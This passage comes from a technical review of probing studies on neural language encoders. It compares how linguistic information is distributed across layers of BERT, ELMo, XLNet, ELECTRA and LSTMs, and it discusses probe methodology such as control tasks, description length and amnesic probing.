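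This explanation is incomplete, because finding conjuncts also depends on later words, yet the score for that task drops from 33.06 at layer 8 to 25.19 at the top layer. At most, the objective and the probe overlap for some tasks, and the scores on those tasks don't drop at the top layer.

### Does depth order the levels of language?

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed that BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language-processing software: part of speech, then phrases and grammatical links, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference. This is a rival account of layer profiles that doesn't rely on competition between features.

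They used two measures. The first takes the scalar-mix weights learned for a task and computes the average layer they point to:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 0, 1 and 2 would give a weighted average layer of 1.1. For the second measure, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Both measures gave the same broad order of tasks in BERT-large, but the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attributed the early improvements to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

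The order also holds only on average, and a later step can revise an earlier one. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT's intermediate layers first favour reading "toronto" as a city. Once the word's role as the thing "smoked" is clear, the probe's prediction changes to an organisation, the sports team.

Liu and colleagues' scores for single layers of BERT-large partly follow this order. Part of speech peaks at layers 13 and 14, grandparent labels at 16, grammatical links at 17 and coreference at 21. But the scores don't fit a simple rule that syntax comes before meaning, because semantic tags peak at layer 13, alongside part of speech, and the classification of semantic links peaks at layer 15, a lower layer than several syntactic tasks.

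If depth orders linguistic levels, as the pipeline account holds, the most abstract tasks should keep improving up to the top layer while simpler ones decline. If the top layers instead replace general features with ones specific to pretraining, abstract tasks should decline there too. In BERT-large, coreference rises from 75.93 to 81.14 between layers 17 and 21 while CCG accuracy falls from 94.13% to 91.83%, as the pipeline account predicts. From layer 21 to layer 24, however, all 21 scores fall, including coreference. The pipeline account can explain this decline only if a further level, which none of the tasks tests, takes over. Tenney and colleagues themselves saw performance drop when they added the last one or two layers, and attributed this to distracting features that led the probe to overfit.

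Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) also criticized the evidence for the pipeline. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they re-examined the earlier probes and found no conclusive support for a separation of surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge by layer. Using a probe that also accounted for word position, training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes the pipeline reading as the emerging consensus about large language models and reports partial confirmation.

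Another problem is that a layer's mixing weight depends on the length of its vectors as well as their content, as Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. If layer 0's vectors were a tenth as long as the others, they would need ten times the weight to contribute equally to the mix. XLNet, a transformer, is close to this case because its layer-0 vectors are far shorter than the rest. An earlier study had inferred from a large weight on layer 0 that XLNet relies on that layer for coreference. BERT's vectors are similar in length across layers, so the problem affects Tenney and colleagues' result less, though Fayyaz and colleagues caution that even small differences could matter.

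### Three encoders with twelve layers each

Fayyaz and colleagues then compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, using twelve-layer versions of all three, so depth cannot explain any differences between them. XLNet predicts words one at a time in a shuffled order, which lets it use context from both sides. ELECTRA classifies each word in a sentence as either original or replaced by a small companion network.

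Instead of accuracy, they measured how briefly one could transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. They trained a probe on growing portions of the data and added up the cost, in bits, of encoding each new portion with the probe trained so far. A layer that makes a property easy to learn gives a short code. Compression is the ratio of the naive code length to this one:

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}}$$

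where $N$ is the number of labels, $K$ the number of possible labels, and MDL the total code length. Coreference has two labels, so the naive code costs one bit per pair. BERT's best layer reaches a compression of 4.58, or about 0.22 bits per pair.

The cells again give the best layer's value, its number and the top layer's value.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 15.25 (8) → 11.06 | 14.13 (6) → 7.26 | 16.15 (8) → 13.62 |
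| Named entities | 16.87 (9) → 15.64 | 15.46 (4) → 10.84 | 16.88 (6) → 14.10 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (7) → 11.46 | 13.32 (4) → 8.40 | 14.44 (7) → 12.47 |
| Coreference | 4.58 (9) → 4.09 | 3.97 (9) → 2.82 | 5.88 (10) → 4.76 |

All three encoders lose linguistic information towards the top layers, so the decline does not depend on one training objective. XLNet loses the most, with its compression for grammatical links halving between layers 6 and 12 and ending below its value at layer 1.

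Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. They suggest that BERT and XLNet must turn context-rich vectors back into particular words near the output, which is a relatively superficial task, while ELECTRA must stay sensitive to context up to the top layer to detect replaced words. The contrast between ELECTRA and XLNet fits this explanation well, but the contrast between ELECTRA and BERT is weaker than their conclusion implies. From its best layer to the top, ELECTRA loses proportionally less than BERT on grammatical links and semantic roles, but more on named entities and coreference. The training objective is a plausible cause, but the encoders also differ in other ways, and comparing trained models can't isolate its effect.

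The profiles also hold for at least one task outside the usual linguistic probes. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained textual entailment classifiers on each frozen layer, XLNet did best in its shallower layers, BERT in the middle and ELECTRA in the deeper layers. Fine-tuning on the same task changed XLNet's layers most, which suggests that layers with little general information benefit more from further training.

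### Larger left-to-right models

Most large language models are now left-to-right transformers, often called decoders, with thirty or more layers. Probing studies of them find much flatter profiles for simple grammatical features. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for "walked"). On English text, linear probes identified inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every depth. Lexeme accuracy began at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, most in BERT-type models and least in the large decoders. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, averaged over the models tested.

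Other recent results on grammar are similar. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's vector with a small number of active features. Classifiers that identified parts of speech from compact sets of these features had an F1, averaged over the categories, of 0.77 near the bottom of a large model, 0.79 in the middle and 0.81 at layer 30, while accuracy stayed at 0.87 or 0.88. The upper layers of these models retain part-of-speech information while also supporting word prediction.

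They appear to give up the identity of the current word, which is probably also what ELMo's upper layers lost most. Li and Subramani describe the models as trading lexical identity for "compact, predictive representations". They also tested saved copies of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, from different stages of pretraining. Lexeme accuracy was highest in the early copies and tended to decline as training went on, while inflection accuracy was high from the start. Depth can't explain this decline, because the copies of each model have the same number of layers and differ in how much they have trained.

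Part of the gap may reflect task difficulty, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, because a lexeme probe must choose among far more labels than an inflection probe. They also trained control probes on random labels assigned to each word form, to see how much a probe could memorise. Lexeme probes did hardly better than these controls at any depth, whereas inflection probes beat them by 0.4 to 0.6. High lexeme accuracy in the lower layers may therefore show mainly that a word's form is easy to recognise there.

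The flat profiles cover only easy, word-level properties. BERT-large loses more than 10 points between its best layer and its top layer on each of conjuncts, grandparent labels and phrase boundaries, compared with about 4 on part of speech in newspaper text. A decoder could likewise keep inflection intact while losing more complex structure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of 147 probing studies, finds that part of speech and other lexical properties score 0.12 higher than average, while hierarchical structure scores 0.06 lower. It finds no significant difference between left-to-right models and the rest, with a coefficient of 0.018 and a standard error of 0.03. The OpenAI transformer's poor scores compared with BERT's are therefore not typical of left-to-right models.

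Further training can even increase grammatical information in the later layers. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained 96 variants of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B and probed nine depths for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Accuracy generally rose, most of all in the later layers, both in models whose training material emphasised particular parts of speech and in the control models. Late layers can therefore take on more general information than ordinary pretraining puts there, though the probes did not test whether the gain displaced other information.

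The evidence for pipeline stages in decoders is weaker. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, combined seven linguistic probes with measures of vector similarity and attention to look for boundaries between groups of layers in eight Llama and Qwen models. They report two boundaries in each model, on average 36% and 73% of the way up in Llama and 11% and 51% in Qwen. However, the 95% interval for each boundary in Llama-2-7B spans 22 of the model's 32 layers, and only one of the eight models has both boundaries in a narrow range, so these estimates are too imprecise to establish where one stage ends and another begins.

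### Why LSTM scores peak at the first layer

Liu and colleagues concluded that LSTM layers, unlike transformer layers, become steadily more task-specific, and they left the cause to future work. Later results show that transformers decline above their peak much as LSTMs do. The mean score falls by 2.9 points in the 4-layer LSTM, 2.7 in ELMo's transformer and 2.1 in BERT-base. The difference left to explain is the transformers' long rise to the peak, which LSTMs reach at once.

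Depth is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the LSTMs and the transformers, since all of these transformers have more layers than either LSTM. The existing encoders allow a partial test. Doubling an LSTM from two layers to four leaves the peak of the mean score at layer 1. Doubling BERT from twelve layers to twenty-four moves the best layer for CCG supertags from 8 to 16, which is two thirds of the way up in both models. Tenney and colleagues noticed the same "stretching effect" in their own measures, where a task tends to keep the same relative position however many layers there are. If LSTMs behaved like this, the 4-layer model would have peaked at a higher layer than the 2-layer one. Depth is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although four layers is still shallow. A proper test would train LSTMs and transformers of equal depth on the same text, which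 none of these studies did. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent-style networks with many layers, make that kind of comparison more practical.

Residual connections give general features a direct pathway upward, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that this pathway matters. In the middle layers, lexeme probes scored about 0.6 to 0.9 on the running vector that residual connections carry, but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of attention alone. However, Peters and colleagues used residual connections between the contextual layers of every network they compared, including both LSTMs, so their presence doesn't distinguish the two architectures. The architectures might still differ in how much each layer changes the vector it receives, but none of these studies varied that.

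The remaining candidate explanation is the way context reaches a word. By the twentieth word, a single LSTM layer has made twenty sequential updates. A transformer layer gathers context in one step, and a structure such as a phrase within a phrase may take several layers to build. A convolutional layer sees only a short window. If this explanation is right, the LSTM should peak first and the gated CNN last. Part-of-speech accuracy fits that order, peaking at layer 1 in the LSTM, layer 2 in the transformer and layer 3 in the gated CNN. The match is suggestive, but it relies on one task with very small differences in accuracy.

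BERT's stretching effect also counts against the simplest version of this explanation. BERT-large's CCG score keeps rising until layer 16, but if syntax needed a fixed number of rounds of attention, it would peak at about layer 8, as BERT-base's does. Training seems to spread syntactic processing across the available layers in transformers but not in LSTMs, and direct access to earlier words does not by itself explain this difference. Testing the explanation would require changing the range of words each layer can access directly while holding depth, data and objective constant.

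## What probing scores can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for a trade-off consists of probing scores that fall towards the top of the network. A score depends on the probe as well as on the vectors, and a property can become harder to predict without disappearing. A fall in scores is therefore not enough to conclude, for instance, that ELMo's upper layers no longer contain the identity of the current word.

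### The data-processing argument

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. Let $R_j$ be the whole sequence of vectors at layer $j$, and let $T$ be a label, such as one word's part of speech. The network computes layer $j+1$ from layer $j$ alone, so

$$I(T; R_{j+1}) \le I(T; R_j)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Taken as a whole, then, no layer can contain more information about grammar than layer 0 does.

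A layer can add information to one word's vector from the words around it, even though the sequence as a whole gains none. This is why part-of-speech probing scores rise steeply from layer 0 to layer 1, since the probe uses only one word's vector. In "Janet will back the bill", the layer-0 vector for "back" does not show that the word is a verb. Layer 1 adds information from "will" and "the" to that vector.

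When a score falls at a higher layer, the information may have vanished, but it may also remain in the vectors of other words, or in the word's own vector in a form that the probe cannot decode. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that in theory it does not vanish at all. They assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, since an exact coincidence among real-valued vectors has practically no chance of occurring. BERT then has an inverse that recovers the sentence $S$ from its vectors, and applying the inequality twice gives

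$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. Under the same assumption, even one word's contextual vector identifies the whole sentence. If that is true at every contextual layer of BERT, those layers all contain the same amount of information about grammar.

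*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a version of this assumption for left-to-right transformers. The difference between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors shows that the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one, and training does not make those vectors equal.

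The proof does not cover LSTMs or BERT. It also treats vectors as real numbers, whereas computers store them with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. The experiments suggest that finite precision matters little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same last-token vector at any layer they tested. They found no matches in 4-bit versions of several models either. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers text from one layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position and checking which one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2's vectors. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

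The upper-layer vectors of a left-to-right transformer therefore still determine the current word, even where a linear probe has difficulty identifying it. The falling lexeme accuracy that Li and Subramani measured in such models must reflect a change in how the vectors encode the word. The proof does not cover ELMo, but ELMo's falling coreference scores could have the same explanation.

This also narrows what Liu and colleagues' fixed-size hypothesis can mean. One of ELMo's contextual vectors has 1,024 numbers, which take up 32,768 bits at 32-bit precision, while a 25-word sentence from a vocabulary of a million words takes only about 500. If general and task-specific features compete for room in the vector, the limit can only be on how much information it can hold in an easily readable form.

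### Usable information and the choice of probe

Two layers can contain the same information and still differ greatly in how useful they are. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are of no use to someone who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

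$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average negative log probability of the correct label that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve given $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the same quantity without $R$. The result is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and the quantity a linear probe estimates if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers. Computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A layer profile therefore rises where the network makes a property linearly readable and falls where the property stops being so, a state that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as high total but low usable information.

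Changing the type of probe can affect the score more than changing the layer. Liu and colleagues trained several probes on the original ELMo to predict great-grandparent labels, which are one step higher in the tree than grandparent labels. For "bill" in "Janet will back the bill", the label is the type of the phrase "will back the bill". A linear probe scored 67.50, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 78.80, and a small LSTM followed by a linear classifier scored 84.96. For comparison, the 4-layer LSTM encoder loses about 6 points on grandparent labels between its first and last contextual layers. Each of the three scores comes from the layer where that probe did best, so they do not show whether a stronger probe would rank the layers differently.

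The hidden-layer and LSTM probes have nearly the same number of weights, so comparing them helps to explain their gains over the linear probe. On grammatical error detection, the linear probe scored 29.37, the hidden-layer probe 47.45 and the LSTM 48.90, so extra capacity accounts for almost all of the improvement. On great-grandparent labels, the LSTM scored another 6 points above the hidden-layer probe, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its ability to combine information from several words. They concluded that ELMo's vectors do not capture the necessary information. That conclusion is too strong, because the information may be in neighbouring vectors, which the LSTM can use, or in the word's own vector in a form that the hidden-layer probe did not learn to decode.

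Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's error can only make the estimate of mutual information too low, so a better probe gives a tighter estimate. This advice is sound for estimating mutual information, but it does not help rank layers. If all contextual layers contain the same information in theory, a perfect probe would score them all equally. Pimentel and colleagues accept that such a probe would reveal facts about language rather than about the vectors.

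Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues tested the output vectors of multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with fastText, which gives each word a vector without context. On part of speech, BERT scored higher in only five languages. In Turkish its estimate was 4.2% lower than fastText's, which is impossible for the true values and reflects the difficulty of training the probe on limited data. The researchers urged the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. Their experiment did not compare layers, so it does not change the empirical rankings.

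### Control tasks

A probe may also do well by memorising which label goes with which word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag for every occurrence, so "back" might always be tagged as a plural noun. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and storing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

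On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags right and 71.2% of random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added capacity improved almost nothing but memorisation.

Selectivity reverses the ranking of ELMo's layers for part of speech. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls 0.6 points on real tags but 6 on random ones, so layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggested that layer 1's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there and is a strong clue to part of speech. They described layer 2 as more selective with all their probes, but with the simpler of two probes for grammatical links, selectivity is 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

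The reversal does not show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because selectivity rises whenever word identity becomes harder to read, even if the property of interest stays equally easy to read. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with selectivity when it tested a method that prompts the language model itself for labels. By this measure, the method would be the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

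Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the standard check on probe accuracy. Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control labels depended on position, and each task and layer had separate control probes.

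In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) removed the effect of word identity more directly. They gave the probe two vectors for each word, one from layer 0 and one from the layer under study, and subtracted the score of a probe that had only layer 0. A higher layer's score therefore doesn't fall when the layer drops information that layer 0 already supplies. In ELMo, layer 1 still scored higher than layer 2 on part of speech, but its lead halved. For the labels of grammatical links, the lead shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so most of the decline from layer 1 to layer 2 on that task has nothing to do with word identity.

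RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, showed a similar pattern. Only the part-of-speech information already present in layer 0 decayed, and the rest persisted into deeper layers. The correction reduced the differences between layers for grammatical links and made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

### Description length

Description-length probing, which Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Besides the online code, which trains the probe on growing portions of the data, Voita and Titov tested a variational code, which adds the cost of transmitting the probe itself to the cost of the labels:

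$$L = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) + \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid x_i, w)}\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights $w$, where $q_0$ is a distribution over weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance and $q$ is the distribution after training. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels $y_i$ given the vectors $x_i$. A probe that memorises needs many precise weights, which makes the first term large. At ELMo's layer 0, for example, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 267,000 bits and the real ones 163,000.

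Description length supports the accuracy ranking, with a much clearer margin. The table compares the measures for part of speech in ELMo.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of the same probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Usable information beyond layer 0, by subtracting scores (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
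| Usable information beyond layer 0, by conditional probing (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |
| Variational code, lower is better (Voita and Titov) | 85,000 bits | 103,000 bits | 1 |
| Online code, lower is better (Voita and Titov) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits | 1 |

Accuracy can be too unstable to rank two good layers. Voita and Titov's two-hidden-layer probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Code lengths ranked the layers in the same order for all five seeds. The variational code ranked layer 1 higher on each of seven tasks, while the online code ranked layer 2 slightly higher on named entities and on relations between nouns.

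Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. The two contextual layers then had practically identical code lengths on all seven tasks, whereas in the trained network layer 2 needed a longer variational code than layer 1 on every task. Training, rather than the extra LSTM layer by itself, therefore makes linguistic properties harder to read from layer 2. This partly answers the worry that the decline in ELMo is merely an effect of depth, but it does not show that limited room is the reason.

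### Information that the network uses

A property can be easy to read from a vector and still play no part in the network's own predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in the 12-layer BERT by removing properties from its vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from a layer's vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that they no longer vary along the directions this classifier uses.
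3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until none does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered vectors through the rest of BERT and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The control removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the top layer with unmasked input, where BERT normally predicts 94% of words correctly.

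| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link labels | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
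| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

BERT's word prediction clearly depends on part of speech. It does not depend on phrase boundaries at this layer, although a probe can identify them with accuracy well above the 59% that constant guessing would achieve. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish this in general, but phrase boundaries clearly show that a probe can detect a property that BERT does not use for word prediction. Phrase boundaries matter slightly more when BERT sees a mask symbol, as it mostly does in pretraining. Removing them then lowers prediction accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

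The number of directions also complicates the idea that features compete for room. Detailed part-of-speech and grammatical link labels together involve far more than the 768 directions available in the vector, so they must share most of them instead of each property having separate space.

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer at a time and measured the effect on BERT's final prediction. With unmasked input, a probe could predict broad part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it lowered word prediction most at layer 11, by 41 points. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points. With masked input, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could predict it accurately only towards the last layers. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7.

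These results make the division between general and task-specific layers less clear. BERT-base's part-of-speech score peaks at layer 6 in Liu and colleagues' data, but word prediction depends on part of speech in layers much nearer the output. A falling score in the upper layers is therefore not evidence that a property no longer matters for the pretraining task.

The method removes only linearly readable information, and it may also remove features that merely correlate with the target. An experiment by Elazar and colleagues shows the first limit. After they removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers with unmasked input, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had rebuilt a linearly readable form of the property from traces that the procedure missed.

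### From linguistic probes to general features

Liu and colleagues also infer that a layer is general from its good performance on linguistic probes. They define transferability by the probing tasks, so the most transferable layer in their study is the one with the best probing scores. Whether those scores predict success on other tasks has to be tested separately.

There are reasons to doubt how much probing scores show. Pimentel and colleagues consider part of speech a poor test of contextual vectors, because most words are hardly ambiguous and a context-free vector already supplies most of the answer. According to Elazar and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues found in 2020 that probing scores do not correlate with the gains from transfer in fine-tuning. However, Hewitt and colleagues tested sentiment, which none of Liu and colleagues' tasks covers, and ELMo's layer 1 beat layer 2 there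 too. Layer 1 added 0.17 bits of usable information beyond layer 0, and layer 2 added 0.13. This is one task in one encoder, but it suggests that layer 1's advantage is not confined to grammar.

Defenders of probing reply that how easily information can be read out is what matters to someone who uses frozen vectors. Hewitt and colleagues point out that replacing each sentence with a unique whole number would preserve all the information in BERT's vectors, yet nobody would want to build a tagger on those numbers. An encoder is useful because it has already done computation that the user's classifier would otherwise have to do.

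The reply is convincing for a user who trains a linear classifier on one layer, because the probing score then measures nearly the same thing as the user's own result. It is weaker for a user who puts a larger network on top, as many ELMo users did, because that network can decode information a linear probe misses. Users choosing a layer should therefore compare layers with the kind of classifier they plan to use.

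## Training experiments that change the objective or the output layer

The top layer of a trained encoder is both the deepest and the closest to the pretraining task, so a layer profile alone can't show which of these causes the decline in general features. Training new networks can help separate the two explanations. If top layers lose general features because they serve the pretraining task, changing the task should change the profile. Adding capacity above the top layer should also change it, because the added capacity could take over some of the word prediction.

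### LSTMs trained on four tasks

*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) compared LSTMs trained for parsing (finding the grammatical links between words), semantic role labelling, translation from English to German, and language modelling. Each network had four contextual layers, counting the role labeller's eight one-directional layers as four pairs. Probes with a hidden layer of 300 units predicted a word's part of speech, the labels of the phrases that contain it, and whether two words share a grammatical link. Guessing would get 50% on the last task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

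| Training task | Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Grammatical link | 68 | 77 | 81 | 88 | 95 |
| | Grandparent label | 57.21 | 75.38 | 79.20 | 80.94 | 82.53 |
| | Part of speech | 99.90 | 99.64 | 98.53 | 94.34 | 89.62 |
| Semantic roles | Grammatical link | 58 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 74 |
| | Grandparent label | 50.41 | 68.12 | 73.94 | 75.49 | 63.25 |
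| | Part of speech | 87.32 | 90.63 | 86.91 | 78.33 | 53.92 |
| Translation | Grammatical link | 61 | 73 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| | Grandparent label | 53.68 | 70.72 | 73.11 | 75.72 | 77.76 |
| | Part of speech | 86.18 | 92.74 | 91.98 | 91.91 | 91.95 |
| Language modelling | Grammatical link | 62 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 73 |
| | Grandparent label | 52.37 | 62.51 | 78.62 | 76.06 | 71.89 |
| | Part of speech | 86.08 | 90.93 | 93.59 | 93.04 | 91.65 |

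At layer 2, the parser and the language model have almost the same accuracy on grandparent labels. The parser keeps improving after that, and its accuracy on grammatical links, which it was trained to find, reaches 95% at the top layer. The language model's accuracy on links peaks at 80% in layer 3 and then falls to 73% at the top. Accuracy therefore does not decline at the top of every deep LSTM.

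The parser also loses part-of-speech information by its top layer. Blevins and colleagues gave it the correct part-of-speech tags as input, so the probe recovers nearly all of them from layer 0. At the top it recovers 89.62%, barely more than the 88.01% it would get by giving each word its most common tag. Parsing depends on part of speech, but the parser's output consists of links, and the tags are evidently of little use in the top layer once they have helped to find those links. The probe recovers only 53.92% of the tags from the role labeller's top layer, so even the identity of the word must be hard to recover there. Blevins and colleagues suggest that in the role labeller and the language model, information specific to the training task replaces syntax that has become redundant. This explanation doesn't depend on the vector being short of space.

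The translation network behaves differently, perhaps because its top layer doesn't produce the output. A second network, the decoder, writes the German sentence from that layer, so the layer has to keep any information the decoder may use. Accuracy on grandparent labels rises up to the top layer, and accuracy on part of speech stays within a point of its peak. But accuracy on grammatical links falls from 73% at layer 1 to 63% at layer 2 and stays there. Blevins and colleagues don't explain the drop. It is hard to reconcile with the rising accuracy on phrase labels over the same layers, and the probe may have trained badly, since it scored exactly 63% at three successive layers.

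The networks differ in more than their objectives. Blevins and colleagues mostly kept the designs and settings that others had tuned for each task, and they warn against comparing absolute scores between networks. Comparing the shapes of the profiles is safer but still carries some risk. The role labeller and the language model, whose scores decline in the top layers on almost everything, both have highway connections (a gated form of residual connection) and were trained on the same corpus. The parser and the translation network have no such connections and were trained on other corpora.

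The language model also complicates the comparison between recurrent and attention-based encoders. Like the deeper version of ELMo, it is a four-layer LSTM, but its scores peak at layer 2 for part of speech and phrase labels and at layer 3 for grammatical links. On grandparent labels, it gains 16 points between layers 1 and 2, while ELMo loses more than 4. The two models differ in training text and connections and were tested with different types of probe, so the cause is unclear. Still, reading a sentence word by word doesn't always produce a peak at layer 1.

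### Eleven labelling tasks on one text

Liu and colleagues removed most of the differences that weaken the four-task comparison. They trained the original two-layer ELMo architecture from scratch on the Penn Treebank, which is newspaper text with hand-annotated grammar. One network learned language modelling, and each of eleven others learned a different labelling task from the same sentences. They then probed every layer on nine target tasks and averaged the scores.

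| Training task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertags | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 |
| Phrase chunks | 54.27 | 62.69 | 63.25 |
| Part of speech | 56.21 | 63.86 | 64.15 |
| Parent label | 54.57 | 62.46 | 61.67 |
| Grandparent label | 55.50 | 62.94 | 62.91 |
| Great-grandparent label | 54.83 | 61.10 | 59.84 |
| Is there a grammatical link? | 53.63 | 59.94 | 58.62 |
| Which kind of grammatical link? | 56.15 | 64.41 | 63.60 |
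| Is there a semantic link? | 53.19 | 54.69 | 53.04 |
| Which kind of semantic link? | 56.28 | 62.41 | 61.47 |
| Conjuncts | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 |
| Language modelling | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 |
| No training | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 |
| Language modelling on 800 million tokens | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 |

Average transfer falls from layer 1 to layer 2 for nine of the eleven labelling tasks. The exceptions are part of speech and chunking, which marks out short phrases. The differences are small, averaging 0.75 points, and the drop of 0.03 for grandparent labels is negligible. The untrained network shows no decline, so passing through a second LSTM layer doesn't by itself lower the scores. The runs suggest that training on almost any task, not just language modelling, makes the top layer slightly less transferable.

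The two exceptions may not need an explanation, because the gains are only 0.56 and 0.29 points and each layer has one reported score. One possible explanation is that part of speech and chunks are general features, so a layer devoted to them loses nothing. CCG supertagging counts against this, because supertags also label single words and the top layer does lose there.

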